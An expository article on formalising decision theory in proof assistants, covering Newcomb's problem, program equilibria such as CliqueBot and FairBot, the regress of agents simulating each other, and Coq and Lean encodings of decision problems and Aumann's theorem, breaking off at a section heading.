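# Formalising decision theory in proof assistants, and stopping the infinite regress when agents model each other

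## Choices as outputs of programs, and what a proof assistant checks

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose between actions when the results depend partly on things outside its control. In most textbook problems the agent is a person, and the rest of the world does not react to how that person thinks. Researchers in one branch instead treat the agent as an algorithm and ask what it should output when others can read it, run it or prove theorems about it. Some of them now write their definitions and proofs in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, because arguments about programs that reason about each other are laborious and error-prone by hand (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*).

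### Two problems and four theories

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In the payoffs below, the row player's number comes first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists label the four payoffs T = 3 (the temptation to defect against a cooperator), R = 2 (the reward for mutual cooperation), P = 0 (the punishment for mutual defection) and S = −1 (the sucker's payoff, for cooperating against a defector). Whatever the other player does, defecting raises your payoff by one and lowers the other player's by three. So defection dominates, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (the only pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing alone), although both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

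The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already studied you and left, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected you to take that box alone. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a version in which 99% of the predictor's past predictions were correct.

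Evidential decision theory recommends the act you would be happiest to learn you had performed. Given that you take one box, you can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that you take both, you can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effects. Your choice cannot change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

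In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the causal theorist defects by the same dominance argument. The evidential theorist's choice depends on the probability p that the other player makes the same choice. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3p − 1 and defecting has 3 − 3p, so the evidential theorist cooperates if p exceeds 2/3.

According to Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, philosophers have debated for fifty-seven years without agreeing on which theory is right. Neal defends taking both boxes against any predictor that people could build today, since it would have to rely on statistical patterns. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor, which he argues would have to simulate your thoughts. You could not then tell whether you were the original or the simulation, so your choice might determine what goes in the box, and causal theory too would recommend taking one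 box. This case is far-fetched for people but ordinary for software, because anyone who has a program's source code can run it.

Two newer theories start from the software case. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines one calculator on Mars and another on Venus, both multiplying 123 by 456. You know the exact state of both machines but have not worked out the product. When you learn that the Mars display shows 56,088, you also know what the Venus display shows, although no signal has passed between them, because the result of the same computation accounts for both. Timeless decision theory applies this to choices, so an agent **chooses as though it controls the output of its algorithm wherever that algorithm runs**. The formal work aims to capture this intuition. Such an agent takes one box, because an accurate prediction comes from a model of the same algorithm,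 and cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself.

Updateless decision theory goes back to Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, who puts the reader in the place of a decision algorithm with access to its own source code and to a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm must return an output string. In the version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes down, the agent first considers every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs and computes

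EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the weight of history E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the best mapping f\* before looking at X, and then returns f\*(X). On Newcomb's problem and against a copy, the answers agree with those of timeless decision theory. The theories part over whether the agent should let what it has already observed change which mapping looks best.

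The intuition applies to instances of the same algorithm, not to things that are merely correlated. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, illustrates this with a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Of the people who chew gum, 90% die of abscesses, compared with 10% of those who don't. But among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die, and among non-carriers, 8% and 11%, so chewing lowers the death rate in both groups. The evidential rule, in its simple form, advises against chewing, because chewing is evidence that you carry the gene. A timeless agent chews, because the gene is not running the agent's algorithm and nothing about the gene depends on what that algorithm returns.

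Exact copies clearly count as "the same algorithm", but other cases are harder. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* lists among the theory's gaps the case of computations that reason about other computations abstractly, without simulating them exactly. Making progress on that case requires a setting in which algorithms are definite objects that other algorithms can take as input.

### Program games and CliqueBot

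In a program game, each of two players submits a program from a fixed set. Each program receives the other's source code as input and returns an action. We write run(p‖q) for the action that program p returns when its input is q. If the players submit p and q, their actions are run(p‖q) and run(q‖p), and the payoff table gives each player's payoff for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning a pair (p, q) such that neither player can get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other keeps theirs.

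The definition makes sense only if every run ends. Tennenholtz (2004), who introduced the concept in *Program Equilibrium*, used a programming language without loops, so every program halts. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) also allows mapping a program that never halts to a default action, such as defection.

The decision theories disagree much less here. The opponent's program reads the program you submit, so your submission causally affects the opponent's action, and a causal decision theorist has the same reason as anyone else to submit a program that elicits cooperation. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call the game analogous to Newcomb's problem and say that philosophical alternatives to causal and evidential decision theory inspired their work on it.

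Two programs that always defect still form a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz found another one. In slightly modernised form, both players submit this:

```
if opponent_source == my_source:
    return C
else:
    return D
```

Barasz and colleagues call this program CliqueBot, and they credit Howard and McAfee with earlier programs that do the same thing. When CliqueBot meets an exact copy, the texts match, so both players cooperate and get 2. If player 1 submits any other program while player 2 keeps CliqueBot, the texts differ, so CliqueBot defects. Player 1 then gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating, both worse than 2. The same holds for player 2, so the pair is an equilibrium in which both players cooperate, even though the game is played only once.

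Tennenholtz bases this on John von Neumann's idea from the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read and compare. He extends the trick to other games. A program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could reach with some combination of strategies, possibly random ones, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that lowest payoff is 0.

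CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, but it is brittle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the original will defect against a copy that differs only by a comment in the code, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe how this might happen innocently. Someone from a different community writes a slightly different CliqueBot, the two versions defect against each other, and both programmers get 0 where they could have had 2. A programmer can patch the problem with a list of acceptable opponents, but must then do all the reasoning in advance, and the patched program still defects against any program missing from the list.

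CliqueBot therefore captures only the easiest part of the intuition, which concerns exact copies. A better program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. It could run the opponent, but two programs that run each other may never finish. It could instead look for a proof that the opponent cooperates, as a program called FairBot does.

### How a program or a sentence can refer to itself

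CliqueBot's code contains the expression `my_source`. One can simply stipulate that every program has access to its own text, and Oesterheld generally does. He adds that the same results hold without the stipulation, because a program can reconstruct its own text. Programmers call a program that prints itself a quine. Here is one in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
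```

The variable `s` holds a template of the whole line, with a gap marked `%r`. The final command fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template, turns the doubled `%%` into a single `%`, and prints the line above exactly. Replacing the printing with a comparison to the opponent's source gives the core of CliqueBot. Kleene's recursion theorem generalises the trick. For any computable procedure that takes a program's source code as an extra input, there is a program that behaves as the procedure does when given that program's own source code.

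Sentences of arithmetic can do the same, though they are only about numbers. Logicians assign a number, the Gödel code, to every formula, proof and program. Duclaux and colleagues build their codes for programs from a rule that packs two numbers x and y into one, (x + y)² + y. The pair (2, 3) becomes 25 + 3 = 28. We can recover the pair from 28 because the largest square below it is 25, so x + y = 5, and the remainder is y = 3, which leaves x = 2. Nesting such pairs packs an entire program into a single number.

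With codes in place, the diagonal lemma shows that self-reference is always available. For any formula F(x) about a number x, there is a sentence G for which Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, proves "G if and only if F holds of the code of G". To construct G, let d(n) be the function that takes the code n of a formula with one free variable, substitutes the number n for that variable, and returns the code of the resulting sentence. Suppose the formula F(d(x)) has code 5000, and let G be the sentence F(d(5000)). By definition, d(5000) is the code of the sentence obtained by substituting 5000 for x in F(d(x)), which is G. So G states that F holds of G's own code, without being defined in terms of itself.

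Barasz and colleagues represent an agent X as a formula with one free variable, and X cooperates with Y if substituting Y's code into X gives a true sentence. A variant of the diagonal lemma supplies a formula that behaves as CliqueBot. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky also uses a diagonal construction to state the theory's rule, which picks the action A with the highest expected utility on the supposition that "this computation" yields A. The phrase refers to the computation in which it appears, and the construction lets the formula refer to its own output without calling itself repeatedly. A program can also contain its own code as text without running forever, as CliqueBot does when it halts after one comparison.

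### What a proof assistant checks

The two proof assistants that matter most here are Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025) and Lean. Both rest on type theory, in which every expression has a type. The payoff table above takes a few lines of Lean, and so does the proof that defection dominates:

```
inductive Action where
  | C
  | D

def payoff : Action → Action → Int
  | .C, .C => 2
  | .C, .D => -1
  | .D, .C => 3
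  | .D, .D => 0

theorem defect_dominates (b : Action) :
    payoff .C b < payoff .D b := by
  cases b <;> decide
```

The opening lines define a type, `Action`, with exactly two members. The function `payoff` takes my action and yours and returns an integer. If you give it a word instead of an action, Lean reports an error before anything runs. The inequality in the theorem is also a type, and its members are the proofs of the inequality. A false statement is a type with no members. Logicians call this idea "propositions as types". A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and a proof that something holds for every b is a function that takes any b and returns a proof for that b. Checking a proof means checking that an expression has its claimed type, which a computer can do mechanically.

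Nobody wants to write such expressions in full, so the words `cases` and `decide` invoke tactics, which are procedures that construct the proof for the user. Here they split into the two possible values of b and compute both sides. Tactics can be long and may have bugs, but these don't harm correctness, because the kernel, a much smaller program, rechecks the finished proof from scratch. It therefore doesn't matter where the proof came from. For example, language models wrote most of the Lean code of Duclaux and colleagues, who rely on the kernel for the validity of the proofs.

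If the kernel has no errors, the conclusion of a checked theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, so a careful reader looks at the axioms. Lean lets users add their own axioms, and the keyword `sorry` lets them leave a hole in a proof and carry on. Duclaux and colleagues report that their proofs have no holes and use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

The definitions need the same scrutiny, because the kernel does not check whether they express what was intended. If I had mistyped the payoff for mutual defection above as 5 instead of 0, defection would still dominate and Lean would still accept the theorem, but mutual defection would be the best outcome for both players, so there would be no dilemma. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the general problem with a hypothetical proving tool that produces a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than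 the mathematician had in mind. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues identify ten definitions on which all their results depend, so that a reader can inspect those and leave the proofs to the machine. Decision theory is more vulnerable to this problem than most of mathematics, since "control" and "the same algorithm" have no agreed formal meaning to check a definition against. For example, a correct proof that two CliqueBots form an equilibrium is only a result about comparing strings.

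When the players themselves search for proofs, the analysis involves two separate proof systems. FairBot searches for proofs in PA, while a researcher who wants to know what FairBot will do uses Lean to prove that a certain PA proof does or does not exist. The notation □φ stands for the arithmetic sentence "φ has a proof", which refers to proofs by their code numbers and can be used in derivations within PA. The claim that φ actually has a proof in PA is made about PA from the outside, and the Lean kernel checks claims of this kind.

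## How mutual prediction turns into infinite recursion

The simplest alternative to CliqueBot's comparison of texts is a program that runs its opponent and copies the result. We can call it CopyBot, and its code is one line:

```
return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

CopyBot runs the opponent's program with CopyBot's own source code as input and returns the resulting action, so no opponent can defect while CopyBot cooperates. If the opponent always defects, CopyBot makes one nested call and defects. It cooperates with any program that always cooperates, whatever comments or variable names the programmer used.

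### Two programs that run each other

The trouble starts when the opponent runs CopyBot in turn. Let A and B be two CopyBots, perhaps by different programmers. To find A's action, we have to follow these calls:

```
run(A‖B)
  needs run(B‖A)
    needs run(A‖B)
      needs run(B‖A)
        ...
```

Each call waits for the one below it, and no call ever returns. To prove this, suppose that run(A‖B) finishes after n steps. Those steps include a complete run of B on A, which in turn includes a complete run of A on B. Each nested run must be shorter than the one containing it, so the inner run of A on B takes fewer than n steps. But it is the same program on the same input as the outermost run, so it must also take exactly n steps, which is a contradiction. On a real computer, each unfinished call takes up memory. Python by default stops after about a thousand nested calls and raises an error,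 which is not an action in the game.

Barasz and colleagues cite this regress as their reason for not basing their cooperative programs on simulation. Simulating an opponent can still terminate, though. Suppose B runs its opponent against a program that always cooperates, and copies the result. When CopyBot meets B, it runs B, which runs CopyBot against the unconditional cooperator, which immediately returns C. Each program then copies that C, so both players cooperate. The calls end because they reach a program that doesn't run any others. Barasz and colleagues take a similar precaution by letting their agents check how an opponent treats third parties only when those third parties are simpler than the agent itself.

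### No answer, two answers, or an answer that never arrives

People use the word "regress" for several different problems, and equations help separate them. In the table, a is A's action, b is B's action, and not-a is the action that A does not take. The programs in every row run forever when they play each other, but the number of solutions to their equations differs between rows.

| Program A | Program B | Equations | Solutions |
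|---|---|---|---|
| Runs B and copies it | Runs A and copies it | a = b, b = a | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Runs B and copies it | Runs A and does the opposite | a = b, b = not-a | None |
| Runs B, ignores the result and cooperates | Runs A and copies it | a = C, b = a | Both cooperate |

In the last row, the programs run forever only because of how A computes its action. If we delete A's unnecessary call to B, A returns C immediately, B copies it, and both programs halt.

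The two CopyBots have a deeper problem, because their equations allow both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If both programs predicted the same one of these outcomes, both predictions would be true. Both players prefer mutual cooperation, but a faster computer or a better method of solving the equations would not determine which solution to pick.

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* gives an example in which a small change in code determines whether two agents cooperate or defect. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise defects. RaifBot defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Both are ways of matching the opponent's move, but two FairBots cooperate with each other and two RaifBots defect. The post concludes that a designer can't build a module that only makes accurate predictions and leave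 the goals to another part of the program, because when several predictions would each come true, the module needs a way to select the preferable one.

The equations a = b and b = not-a have no solution, because together they imply a = not-a. No method of prediction can give both programs a correct answer, however long it runs. If the programs can randomise, both can cooperate with probability 1/2, which satisfies the requirements that A's probability equal B's and that B's equal one minus A's. Reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle, use randomness in this way.

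Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge proposed looking for "fixed points", combinations of actions that satisfy every player's conditions at once. Barasz and colleagues later objected that this does not give an algorithm for choosing an action, because there are often several fixed points or none.

### Why no program predicts every opponent

Suppose a program P takes the source code and input of any program, always halts, and correctly predicts what that program will do. We can then write OppositeBot, which obtains its own source code by the quine trick, runs P on that code and its current input, and returns the action that P did not predict. Since P always halts, OppositeBot halts too, and P's prediction is wrong. So **no program that always halts can correctly predict every program that can run it**. This is a diagonal argument, and the same construction shows that no program can decide,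 for every program, whether it halts.

The same argument applies to players who each try to choose the best reply to the other. The difficulty does not arise for such players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is always the best reply and they need not predict each other's moves. Prediction matters in Matching Pennies, where each player shows heads or tails. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

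CopyBot wins for the row player against any opponent that returns an action, because it matches that action. The column player can do equally well with a program that runs its opponent and does the opposite. When these two programs play each other, neither halts, so the result depends on the default actions that the rules assign to programs that never halt. If the defaults match, CopyBot beats every possible program, and the column player has no program that always gives the best reply. If the defaults differ, the column player's program beats every possible program, and the row player has no program that always gives the best reply.

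Economists studied such problems in the 1980s by modelling players as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer program. In a passage from *Modeling Rational Players* (1988) that Barasz and colleagues quote, Binmore proposes that the players exchange their Gödel numbers before the game begins, so that each has the other's full description. He also holds that a rational player should be able to exploit opponents who play badly, not just do well against opponents who reason as it does. He compares a player who cannot do this to a bridge expert who usually loses and explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly.

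Anderlini (1990), in *Some Notes on Church's Thesis and the Theory of Games*, proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. The result holds even when all the machines are economic optimisers, so it does not depend on perverse opponents that exist only to spoil predictions. Zame and Nachbar (1996) found a related problem in repeated games. If players are finite automata (machines with a fixed amount of memory), every strategy has a best reply that an automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find it. Allowing Turing machines does not remove this problem.

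*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning 1992) shows that players can still act rationally if we consider only a natural class of solvable games and only opponents who also use rational algorithms. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Many other combinations of games and opponents also allow rational play, but each needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

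These theorems don't stop a program from predicting many opponents. The diagonal argument requires an opponent that can run the predictor and that does the opposite of what the predictor reports, and most programs do neither. CopyBot correctly predicts every program that halts when it meets CopyBot, without first determining which programs those are.

Limits on computing time can also rule out OppositeBot. Suppose every opponent halts within a million steps. A predictor with enough extra steps to cover the overhead of simulation can run any of them to the end, so it will always be right. OppositeBot is not among these opponents, because running the predictor would take it over the limit. The predictor in Newcomb's problem is in roughly the same position, since it can study you but you can't study it. Two players can't both be in this position, because each would need more steps than the other.

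Hidden information can also make prediction difficult. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) considers players who are uncertain about each other's payoffs and have to learn from past play. In some games, perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict each other. In a program game, by contrast, each player's whole program is visible.

### The regress of conditionality

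So far the programs have reacted to each other's actions. A careful player would want to know more than that. Suppose your opponent follows a fixed rule that turns a correct prediction of your action into an action of its own. With two actions, there are only four such rules, and the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma above give your best reply to each:

| Opponent's rule | You get, if you cooperate | You get, if you defect | Better choice |
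|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 3 | Defect |
| Always defect | −1 | 0 | Defect |
| Copy your action | 2 | 0 | Cooperate |
| Do the opposite | −1 | 3 | Defect |

An agent should cooperate only with the copier. Defecting against an unconditional cooperator earns the agent 3, so predicting that the opponent will cooperate isn't enough reason to cooperate. The agent should cooperate only if the opponent would cooperate *if and only if* the agent does.

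Now suppose your opponent reasons in the same way. It wants to know which of the four rules you follow before it chooses. But neither of you follows any of the four, since each player's choice depends on the other's rule and not merely on the other's action. You cooperate only if the opponent cooperates only if you cooperate only if the opponent does, and so on. Yudkowsky calls this the "infinite regress of conditionality" in a 2009 post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*.

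A longer list of rules doesn't help. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign an action to each of the four rules, and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to assign an action to each of those sixteen. There are always more ways to respond to the rules on a list than there are rules on it, so no list contains every response to its own rules. Programs avoid this growth because each program is a finite text and can take any program as input, including itself, but some of these runs never end.

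Yudkowsky wrote that his timeless decision theory worked only when the other agent's decision could be treated as a function of one argument, your own choice. In Newcomb's problem, the description of the predictor supplies this function. Parfit's Hitchhiker is another example. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is expert at reading faces will take you to town only if you will really pay $100 on arrival. The driver's decision depends on whether you would pay, so you can compare paying and being rescued with refusing and being left behind. Yudkowsky said he knew of no general solution for cases where the other agent's decision may depend on how yours depends on its own.

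He did have an answer for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players use the same reasoning on the same problem, you can expect their choices to match before you have worked out either one. This symmetry replaces the missing function and leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so you cooperate.

One commenter on the post questioned this step, remarking that if arguments from symmetry are allowed, nobody needs a new decision theory to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reply was that an agent needs both a proof that the outputs are equal and a theory that permits it to use that proof when comparing its options. Timeless decision theory permits this, but causal decision theory does not. Another commenter pointed out that identical strategies can produce different behaviour if they are random, just as two fair coins often land differently. The argument from symmetry therefore holds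 for deterministic programs with the same input, but random programs would also need to share their source of randomness.

Symmetry doesn't help when the players are unlike each other. If the driver in the desert also made a decision that depended on your whole way of deciding, you would choose between paying and refusing, while the driver would choose between stopping and driving on. Neither of your options corresponds to one of the driver's. With many agents who have different options and payoffs, there may be no correspondence at all. Even in a perfectly symmetrical game, symmetry can lead to the wrong outcome. If two cars meet at a bridge with room for one, one of them has to wait, but two identical deterministic programs with identical inputs will either both go or both wait.

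A more general reply is that agents can **reason about each other's programs without running them**. Suppose a program performs an enormous calculation and then cooperates whatever the result. Anyone who reads the last line can tell that it will cooperate if it halts. Agents also don't need to form an endless series of beliefs about each other's beliefs, because each can analyse the other's source code, which is finite and determines how the other will respond to its own code. FairBot does this by searching for proofs, and Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots cooperate even if they are written in different languages.

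Some software already analyses other software this way. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* gives the example of Mayhem, which won a 2016 automated hacking contest held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Mayhem builds a formal model of a target program and traces the possible paths from input to output. This is good evidence that one program can analyse another from the outside, but weaker evidence about mutual prediction, because the targets were not designed to analyse Mayhem and react to what they found.

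Reasoning cannot solve equations that have no solution. The same post describes ContrarianBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. Against itself it cooperates, but if its proof system is sound, that system cannot prove this, because a proof would make it defect.

### One agent deciding how to decide

A regress can also arise with only one agent. An agent that chooses by calculating what follows from its own choice has to represent the output of the calculation it is still carrying out. *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) suggests breaking this loop by "counterfactual surgery". Inside the calculation, the agent treats the calculation's output as a free variable, disconnected from whatever produces it, and works out only what follows from each possible value.

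Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, deals with a different one-agent problem, which arises because thinking takes effort. In a version of his example, you can take $100 or an unknown prize, which is $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. You can see the number, but checking whether it is prime takes effort, so you have to decide whether to check. You may also be unsure how hard the check would be, and could buy a book of algorithms first, but then you have to decide whether the book is worth buying. Assuming that you choose the best way of choosing seems as naive as assuming that you choose the best action, and the same doubt applies at every level above.

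Lipman looks for a set of options that is complete, meaning that it already includes every way of reducing your uncertainty about the options in it. If U(O) is your uncertainty about the options O, and D lists the options you have for resolving a given uncertainty, he needs a set with O = D(U(O)). He starts with the basic actions, adds ways of choosing among them, then ways of choosing among those, and so on. Even all the finite levels together may leave something out. For example, a procedure that performs one calculation from each level in turn, without end, doesn't belong to any finite level.

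So Lipman continues past the finite levels, using the transfinite ordinals, which extend counting beyond all the ordinary numbers. He limits how much information a single calculation can use, because otherwise the possible calculations would always outnumber the states of uncertainty they are about. This also limits how many different levels any one procedure can draw on. If the sequence of levels is long enough, it reaches a stage that no procedure can go beyond, and the set of options stops growing. Lipman argues that we can then assume the agent picks the option it thinks best, although its opinion may be badly mistaken.

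The modeller uses these levels to find out whether a consistent description of the agent exists. The agent doesn't have to work through them. Lipman notes that his proof does not show how to construct that description, and that no procedure in it can resolve the uncertainty about itself. This kind of result doesn't help two CopyBots, because they have to return an action after finitely many steps.

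## Writing decision problems and rationality assumptions in Coq, Isabelle and Lean

To put a decision problem into a proof assistant, you have to give every part of it a type. A simple problem needs a type of actions, a world function that takes the agent's strategy and returns an outcome, and a preference that ranks the outcomes. The strategy is itself a function from what the agent can observe to an action. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, for example, the agent turns one string into another, so a strategy would have type `string -> string`.

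### Newcomb's problem in Coq

In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing useful before choosing, so its strategy can be a function from `unit`, a type with a single value `tt`, to actions. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars because Coq builds its basic natural numbers by repeatedly adding one to zero, which would be slow for a million.

```
Inductive Act := OneBox | TwoBox.

Definition payout (prediction choice : Act) : nat :=
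  match prediction, choice with
  | OneBox, OneBox => 1000
  | OneBox, TwoBox => 1001
  | TwoBox, OneBox => 0
  | TwoBox, TwoBox => 1
  end.

Definition world_call (agent : unit -> Act) : nat :=
  payout (agent tt) (agent tt).

Definition world_fixed (p : Act) (agent : unit -> Act) : nat :=
  payout p (agent tt).

Theorem one_box_wins :
  world_call (fun _ => TwoBox) < world_call (fun _ => OneBox).

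Theorem two_box_wins : forall p : Act,
  world_fixed p (fun _ => OneBox) < world_fixed p (fun _ => TwoBox).
```

The preference here is `<`, so more money is better. In `world_call`, the predictor calls the agent's function, which then runs again to make the actual choice. The agent gets 1 for taking both boxes and 1000 for taking one. In `world_fixed`, the prediction `p` comes from outside. Taking both boxes then gives 1001 instead of 1000 if `p` is `OneBox`, and 1 instead of 0 if `p` is `TwoBox`.

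Both theorems are true, and they don't conflict, because they are about different functions. Someone who wants to argue for one box or for two now has to argue that one of these definitions describes the problem correctly. **The dispute has moved from the proof to the definition.**

It makes no difference if the predictor sometimes errs. Let `other` swap the two actions, and replace the body of `world_call` with this:

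```
99 * payout (agent tt) (agent tt)
  + payout (other (agent tt)) (agent tt)
```

This is a hundred times the expected payoff, in thousands of dollars, against a predictor that is right 99% of the time. It comes to 99,000 for one box and 1,100 for two, which correspond to the $990,000 and $11,000 of the evidential calculation. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* describes a game-theoretic analysis with a similar conclusion. In that analysis, the two ways of filling in the details give two different games, each with its own optimal strategy, and neither strategy depends on whether the predictor is infallible or on any view about free will.

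In 2011 a contributor to the forum LessWrong proposed doing all of decision theory in this style. A problem would count as fully formal only once someone had written it as two functions that pass a type checker: a world function from strategies to outcomes, and a preference function that orders the outcomes. The contributor knew of no decision theory in the literature that met this standard. Another reader asked whether anyone had at least proved that causal decision theory prescribes taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The reply was that nobody had, because causal decision theory is too vague to formalise until someone disambiguates it, and at least one disambiguation prescribes taking one box while at least one other prescribes taking both.

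The code supports this, because `agent tt` occurs twice in `world_call`, and the definition of causal theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* doesn't specify which occurrences an option causes. If the agent is choosing one action on one occasion, the option causes only the second occurrence, and we should hold the first fixed. If the agent is choosing what its function returns, the option causes both.

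We can make the choice explicit by giving the predictor a copy of the agent under a different name:

```
payout (copy tt) (agent tt)
```

Given the hypothesis `copy = agent`, Coq can rewrite this as `world_call`. If we hold `copy` fixed while comparing different agents, we get `world_fixed` again. Everyone agrees that the hypothesis is true of the actual agent. People disagree about whether to keep it when asking what would happen if the agent chose differently, and Coq's logic doesn't settle that question.

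The 2011 proposal was a plan with some partial drafts, and its author had not yet proved the results it announced. When a reader objected to its use of a particular programming language (a subset of Standard ML) and suggested Turing machines instead, the author replied, correctly, that it is enormously easier to prove things about functional programs. The formalisations below all use functional programs.

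In this encoding, world functions can call a Coq function but can't read its source code. A predictor that compares source code, as CliqueBot does, needs programs to be represented as data, with an evaluator to run them. Coq also requires every function to terminate, so two agents that call each other can't be written directly.

### Aumann's theorem without common knowledge

In 1995 Robert Aumann published a theorem that players who take turns in a game will play by backward induction if they have common knowledge that they are all rational. Not everyone accepts the theorem. In *The Inductive and Modal Proof Theory of Aumann's Theorem on Rationality*, Vestergaard, Lescanne and Ono (2006) rebuilt it in Coq to find out which assumptions it depends on.

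Here is one of their small games, with the first player's payoff given first:

```
Player 1 -- left  --> (1, 0)
         -- right --> Player 2 -- left  --> (7, 5)
                               -- right --> (0, 10)
```

If the game reaches player 2, that player goes right, because 10 is more than 5. Player 1 would then get 0 by going right and 1 by going left, so player 1 goes left. Solving the last choices first and working back to the start is called backward induction. Here it gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 0, though both would prefer 7 and 5.

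A statement p is common knowledge when everyone knows p, everyone knows that everyone knows p, and so on without end. Logicians express this chain with a single equation by defining C(p), meaning "p is common knowledge", as the weakest statement X that holds exactly when p is true and everyone knows X. The Coq development can therefore handle the whole chain with a few finite rules.

The development represents a strategy profile (a plan for every player) as a tree. Each branching point records whose turn it is, that player's planned move, and the two subtrees. Each leaf holds the payoffs. One function follows the planned moves to find the payoffs. Another produces the statement that the profile is a backward-induction solution, meaning that at every branching point the planned move gives the player whose turn it is at least as high a payoff as the alternative. Statements about knowledge belong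 to a separate data type with its own rules of proof, so the kernel checks claims about what follows from those rules.

Aumann defines a rational player as one who never *knowingly* continues with a strategy that gives a lower payoff than another would have. Let q mean "the player's planned move gives at least as high a payoff as the alternative", and let K mean "the player knows that". Rationality then implies only ¬K¬q, that the player doesn't know q is false, but backward induction requires q itself.

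The standard axiom T of the logic of knowledge, Kp → p, means that whatever a player knows is true. It can't bridge that gap, because here we start from what a player doesn't know. We would need ¬K¬p → p, which means that whatever a player doesn't know to be false is true. This can't hold in general. If you don't know how a coin landed, you can rule out neither heads nor tails, so the coin would have landed both ways.

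Aumann's theorem needs the rule only in the case where it is common knowledge that the player can't rule q out. Vestergaard and his co-authors found no compelling argument in proof theory for or against allowing this. They replaced it with an axiom that they call decidable-T:

(p ∨ ¬p) → (¬K¬p → p).

The rule now applies only to questions that someone can settle. Players may not keep treating a statement as possible when they can work out that it is false. The condition p ∨ ¬p restricts the rule because the logic is constructive, so a proof of "p or not p" must contain either a proof of p or a proof of ¬p. In classical logic the condition holds for every p, and the axiom would turn back into the disastrous general rule. When payoffs are natural numbers, a short program can decide every comparison, so the condition is met.

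Vestergaard and colleagues proved from this axiom that rationality implies backward induction. The core of the proof is an induction on the tree that takes fourteen elementary steps. The theorem, which they named `Aumann_noC`, doesn't mention common knowledge. They then recovered Aumann's original statement by adding one step, that whatever is common knowledge is true.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because the strategy profile already contains every player's plan. When player 1 compares left with right in the game above, the payoff for going right depends on player 2's plan, so player 1 doesn't need a theory of why player 2 would follow it. Knowing that the others are rational would matter to a player who had to predict their plans. The new axiom is also a strong assumption, since it rules out players who miss a comparison they could have made. The formal proof does not show that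 Aumann's critics were wrong, but it does identify the step from ¬K¬q to q as the one they should challenge.

The same inductive treatment of trees had already produced a Coq proof of Kuhn's theorem, that every finite game of this type has a Nash equilibrium. *An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017) describes how others generalised that proof and extended the approach to some infinite games. The usual argument for the paper's own theorem extends the players' partial preferences to complete rankings. This step takes a line on paper but is laborious to formalise, so the paper gives a new argument that avoids it and checks that argument in both systems.

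### Games with no last move

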